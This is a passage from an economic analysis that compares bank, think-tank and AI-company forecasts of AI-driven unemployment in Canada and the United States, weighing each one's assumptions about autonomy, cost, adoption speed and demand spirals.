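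The results are probably too mild for the amount of AI the model assumes. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, points out that the model excludes recessions and the possibility that AI job losses weaken spending and cause more layoffs. It also excludes robots that could do the physical work displaced clerks are expected to move into. In the model, anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the normal wage for the new job, although real career changers often start near the bottom.

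However, the extreme scenario may assume too much AI. In it, the US economy is growing by 15% a year at the start of 2030, a pace it has reached only during the Second World War. The Canadian financial cooperative Desjardins (2026) collected forecasts from central banks and other economists and found that most expected AI to add about 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth. That is in line with the modest scenario, in which growth in 2030 is 2.4% instead of 2%. An economist who accepts those growth forecasts would have trouble also defending 12% unemployment, unless AI replaced many workers while making production only slightly cheaper.

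### Two very different Canadian scenarios

In June, Lalonde and colleagues ran three AI scenarios through Scotiabank's model of the economy. In the first, which they consider relatively unlikely, AI raises productivity with no net job losses. In the second, productivity rises by the same amount, but unemployment also rises by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in Canada and the United States.

The economists chose that rise before they ran the model. They started from a forthcoming Bank of Canada estimate that unemployment in occupations exposed to AI could increase by 1.2 points. About 30% of workers are in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, so the overall rate rises by

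1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 points.

To get TD's range the same way, unemployment in those occupations would have to rise by 2.3 to 4.7 points. Lalonde and colleagues warn against reading their figure as a precise estimate. The model is more informative about the effect on GDP. Canada's GDP initially falls about 0.3% below its normal path because people who have lost their jobs spend less, but it is roughly 1.5% above that path by 2032. In the United States, where the economists assume a larger productivity gain, GDP stays above its normal path throughout.

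In Scotiabank's downside scenario, investors realise that AI won't deliver the profits they expected. American shares fall by about 20% and Canadian ones by 15%, and companies and households cut spending. By the end of 2027, GDP is about 2% below its normal path in the United States and 1.75% below in Canada. People would lose jobs in this scenario too, but because AI fell short of expectations rather than because it replaced them.

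Signal49 Research ran a stress test in which Canada's unemployment rate peaks at 10.3% in 2033, compared with 5.8% in its ordinary forecast. The 4.5-point difference is more than three times the top of TD's range. Employment in 2032 is 1.2 million below the ordinary forecast but only 142,000 below its 2025 level, so nearly all of the missing jobs are ones that employers never create. This would hurt people entering the labour force most.

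The stress test leaves out almost everything that might slow automation, including financing, regulation, worker resistance and the cost of the technology. It also leaves out new occupations that might emerge. Signal49 Research says its immigration assumption drives the size of the increase in unemployment, because the labour force keeps growing as planned while hiring stops. A government facing 10% unemployment would very likely admit fewer workers. The later recovery, however, depends on extra public spending on health care, defence and infrastructure, which a government might not provide.

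In this scenario, goods-producing industries have 7.8% fewer jobs in 2045 than in the ordinary forecast, while financial services have 3.7% more. Insurance clerks might not share in that growth, but the pattern is nearly the opposite of the Anthropic Institute's, in which office workers lose and manual workers gain. The two patterns can't both be a good guide to where displaced clerks should look for work. The Anthropic Institute's seems more likely over the next few years, since AI is advancing faster in office tasks than in physical ones.

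### The case for unemployment above 10%

When Amodei gave his warning, he acknowledged that people mostly used AI to help with their work, but expected companies to move towards having it do the work instead, perhaps within a couple of years. His range of 10–20% covered the following one to five years, so his warning could still come true as late as May 2030.

Among the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, only the extreme change scenario reaches even the lower half of that range. With very slow wage adjustment, it reaches 15.2%. Reaching 20% would require AI to advance even faster, robots to take over physical jobs too, or falling demand to add to the losses.

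Citrini's scenario relies on falling demand. Companies replace office workers with AI agents, the workers spend less, and other companies lose sales and cut costs by replacing more of their own staff. *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* (Johnson, 2026) summarizes Citrini's argument that nothing naturally stops this process, since AI doesn't buy restaurant meals or car insurance. Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP", output that shows up in the statistics but doesn't become income for workers.

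How bad such a spiral gets depends on how many further jobs each lost job destroys. If the number is 0.5, then 100 jobs lost to AI lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of

100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200.

The spiral has no natural end only if each lost job destroys at least one more, but a spiral that ends can still do serious harm. If each lost job destroyed 0.5 more on average, AI would need to add only 3.1 percentage points to US unemployment directly for the rate to rise from 4.0% to Citrini's 10.2%.

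Johnson replies that companies invest in AI to make money, so a collapse in household spending would lead them to invest less. That is a good argument against expecting endless spending on data centres, but a weaker one against expecting a claims clerk to lose her job, because the insurer she works for could still use existing AI. The insurer would also get all the savings from replacing her, while her reduced spending would mostly hurt other companies. Johnson's better objection is that millions of office jobs can't disappear within two years if companies first have to redesign their work, settle who is liable for mistakes and clean up their data.

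By late 2026, Citrini's timetable was already hard to meet. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November and would have to rise 6.2 points in 19 months to reach 10.2% by June 2028. In the 2008–09 recession, it rose five points in nearly two years.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts what AI will be able to do. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

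If they are right, AI will meet TD's autonomy condition years before the period that TD's downside scenario covers. Adoption could speed up too, because an agent better than the best engineers could connect itself to an insurer's databases and test itself on old claims. But it would still need regulators' approval and customers' trust. The forecast also rests mainly on an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one company, where the users are unusually skilled and face few regulators. In the same month, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. A 35–65% chance of such a large leap by the end of 2027 therefore seems too high, though a leap a few years later is hard to rule out.

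Other forecasters have also become more pessimistic. Goldman Sachs raised its displacement estimate from 6–7% to as much as 9%, although it changed its method. In January, HCAMag's *AI to cost Canada 555,000 jobs by 2030 before rebounding* reported that Signal49 Research, then called the Conference Board of Canada, expected full adoption to leave employment 2.6% lower than in the ordinary forecast in 2030 but 2.1% higher by 2045. In the institute's June scenario, the loss peaks at 5.3% in 2032 and there is no lasting gain in jobs. Part of the change between the institute's two forecasts may come from a different mix of technologies.

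### Replies from the sceptics

Oxford Economics argues that mass unemployment would require AI to produce huge productivity gains and mainly replace workers instead of helping them. It considers this combination improbable because there is plenty of evidence that AI helps people do their jobs better. Korinek and colleagues would probably agree that both conditions are necessary. Their extreme scenario assumes both, with productivity more than doubling on the tasks AI affects and AI doing 90% of its work without a worker. Whether AI will meet these conditions remains disputed. Evidence that it mostly assists people today can't settle that, and Oxford Economics allows that AI might be better at automating jobs than earlier technologies were.

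Rosalie Wyonch of the C.D. Howe Institute objects that Canadian businesses are adopting AI steadily, with no sign of rapid acceleration. The figures support this, since the odds of use grew by a factor of 2.1 in one year and only 1.7 in the next. But even at the slower pace, half of Canadian businesses will use AI in less than three years.

Desjardins offers the internet boom as a precedent. Between 1996 and 2005, American productivity grew by 3.1% a year, about twice as fast as in the previous decade. Growth in employment and hours slowed, yet unemployment fell and hourly pay rose faster. This is good evidence that a productivity boom doesn't have to cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about AI, because the internet needed many people to build websites and run online shops, and AI may do more of the equivalent work itself. Desjardins also mentions other causes of those results,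 including trade agreements and population changes, and warns of lower employment if AI displaces many more jobs than it creates.

### Which of TD's conditions each forecaster expects

Forecasters disagree most about when AI will work autonomously. The AI Futures Project expects it to do so in AI research in 2027 and, quite possibly, in nearly all tasks by the end of that year. Citrini's scenario assumes autonomous AI in most office work by 2028, and Amodei's warning assumes it by 2030 at the latest. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario assumes less, because AI can still do only half of all tasks in 2030. TD's economists doubt that AI will get that far soon. Schickling seems to agree, since he compares today's AI to cash machines.

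Few of the other forecasts treat cost as a serious obstacle. Signal49 Research leaves out the cost of investment, and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios have no separate assumption about the price of AI. Lalonde and colleagues, however, think high bills could slow adoption or speed up job cuts. The others are probably right to worry less about cost if AI does become autonomous, because it would then need little human checking.

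Rapid adoption can be tested against data sooner than the other conditions. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for 10% of the work it could help with, which puts the odds of use at 0.11. In the substantial scenario, the share reaches 40% three and a half years later, which raises the odds sixfold to 0.67. For that to happen, the odds must double about every 1.4 years, compared with every three years in the modest scenario and every 11 months in the extreme one.

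The share of American businesses using AI has recently grown at almost exactly the substantial scenario's pace, with the odds that a business uses AI doubling about every 1.4 years. Daily use by American workers has grown more slowly, doubling every 2.2 years, a pace between the modest and substantial scenarios'. Neither figure measures the share of work done with AI, but both suggest that adoption is too slow for the extreme scenario and too fast for the modest one. TD's third condition may therefore be partly met by 2030, enough for unemployment to rise as it does in TD's downside scenario but not enough for a job apocalypse.

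The scenarios stay close together at first, so a government that waited until it was sure of the extreme one would have little time to prepare for it. Korinek and colleagues assume that people would use AI for about 2% of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. Two years later, the figures are 4%, 12% and 30%.

### Commercial interests

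Most of these forecasters have something to gain from being believed. Banks lend to companies that build or buy AI, use AI to cut their own costs, and don't want to alarm their mortgage customers. Anthropic sells AI, so claiming that AI can replace staff helps it sell its product, although warning of 20% unemployment also invites regulation. Citrini earns money from investors' attention, and alarming scenarios attract more of it.

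But these interests don't reliably predict what someone will forecast. Anthropic employs both Amodei and the economists whose middle scenario has 4.6% unemployment. TD Bank owns both TD Economics and TD Asset Management, which was much more pessimistic. A forecaster's motives are a reason to check the assumptions, but not to reject the result. The Anthropic Institute has an online tool that lets anyone change the inputs to its scenarios. Its starting estimate of AI's reach deserves checking, because it is based on how people use Anthropic's own Claude and may not represent other AI systems. TD's range is harder to check, since The Canadian Press reported the result without the assumptions behind it.
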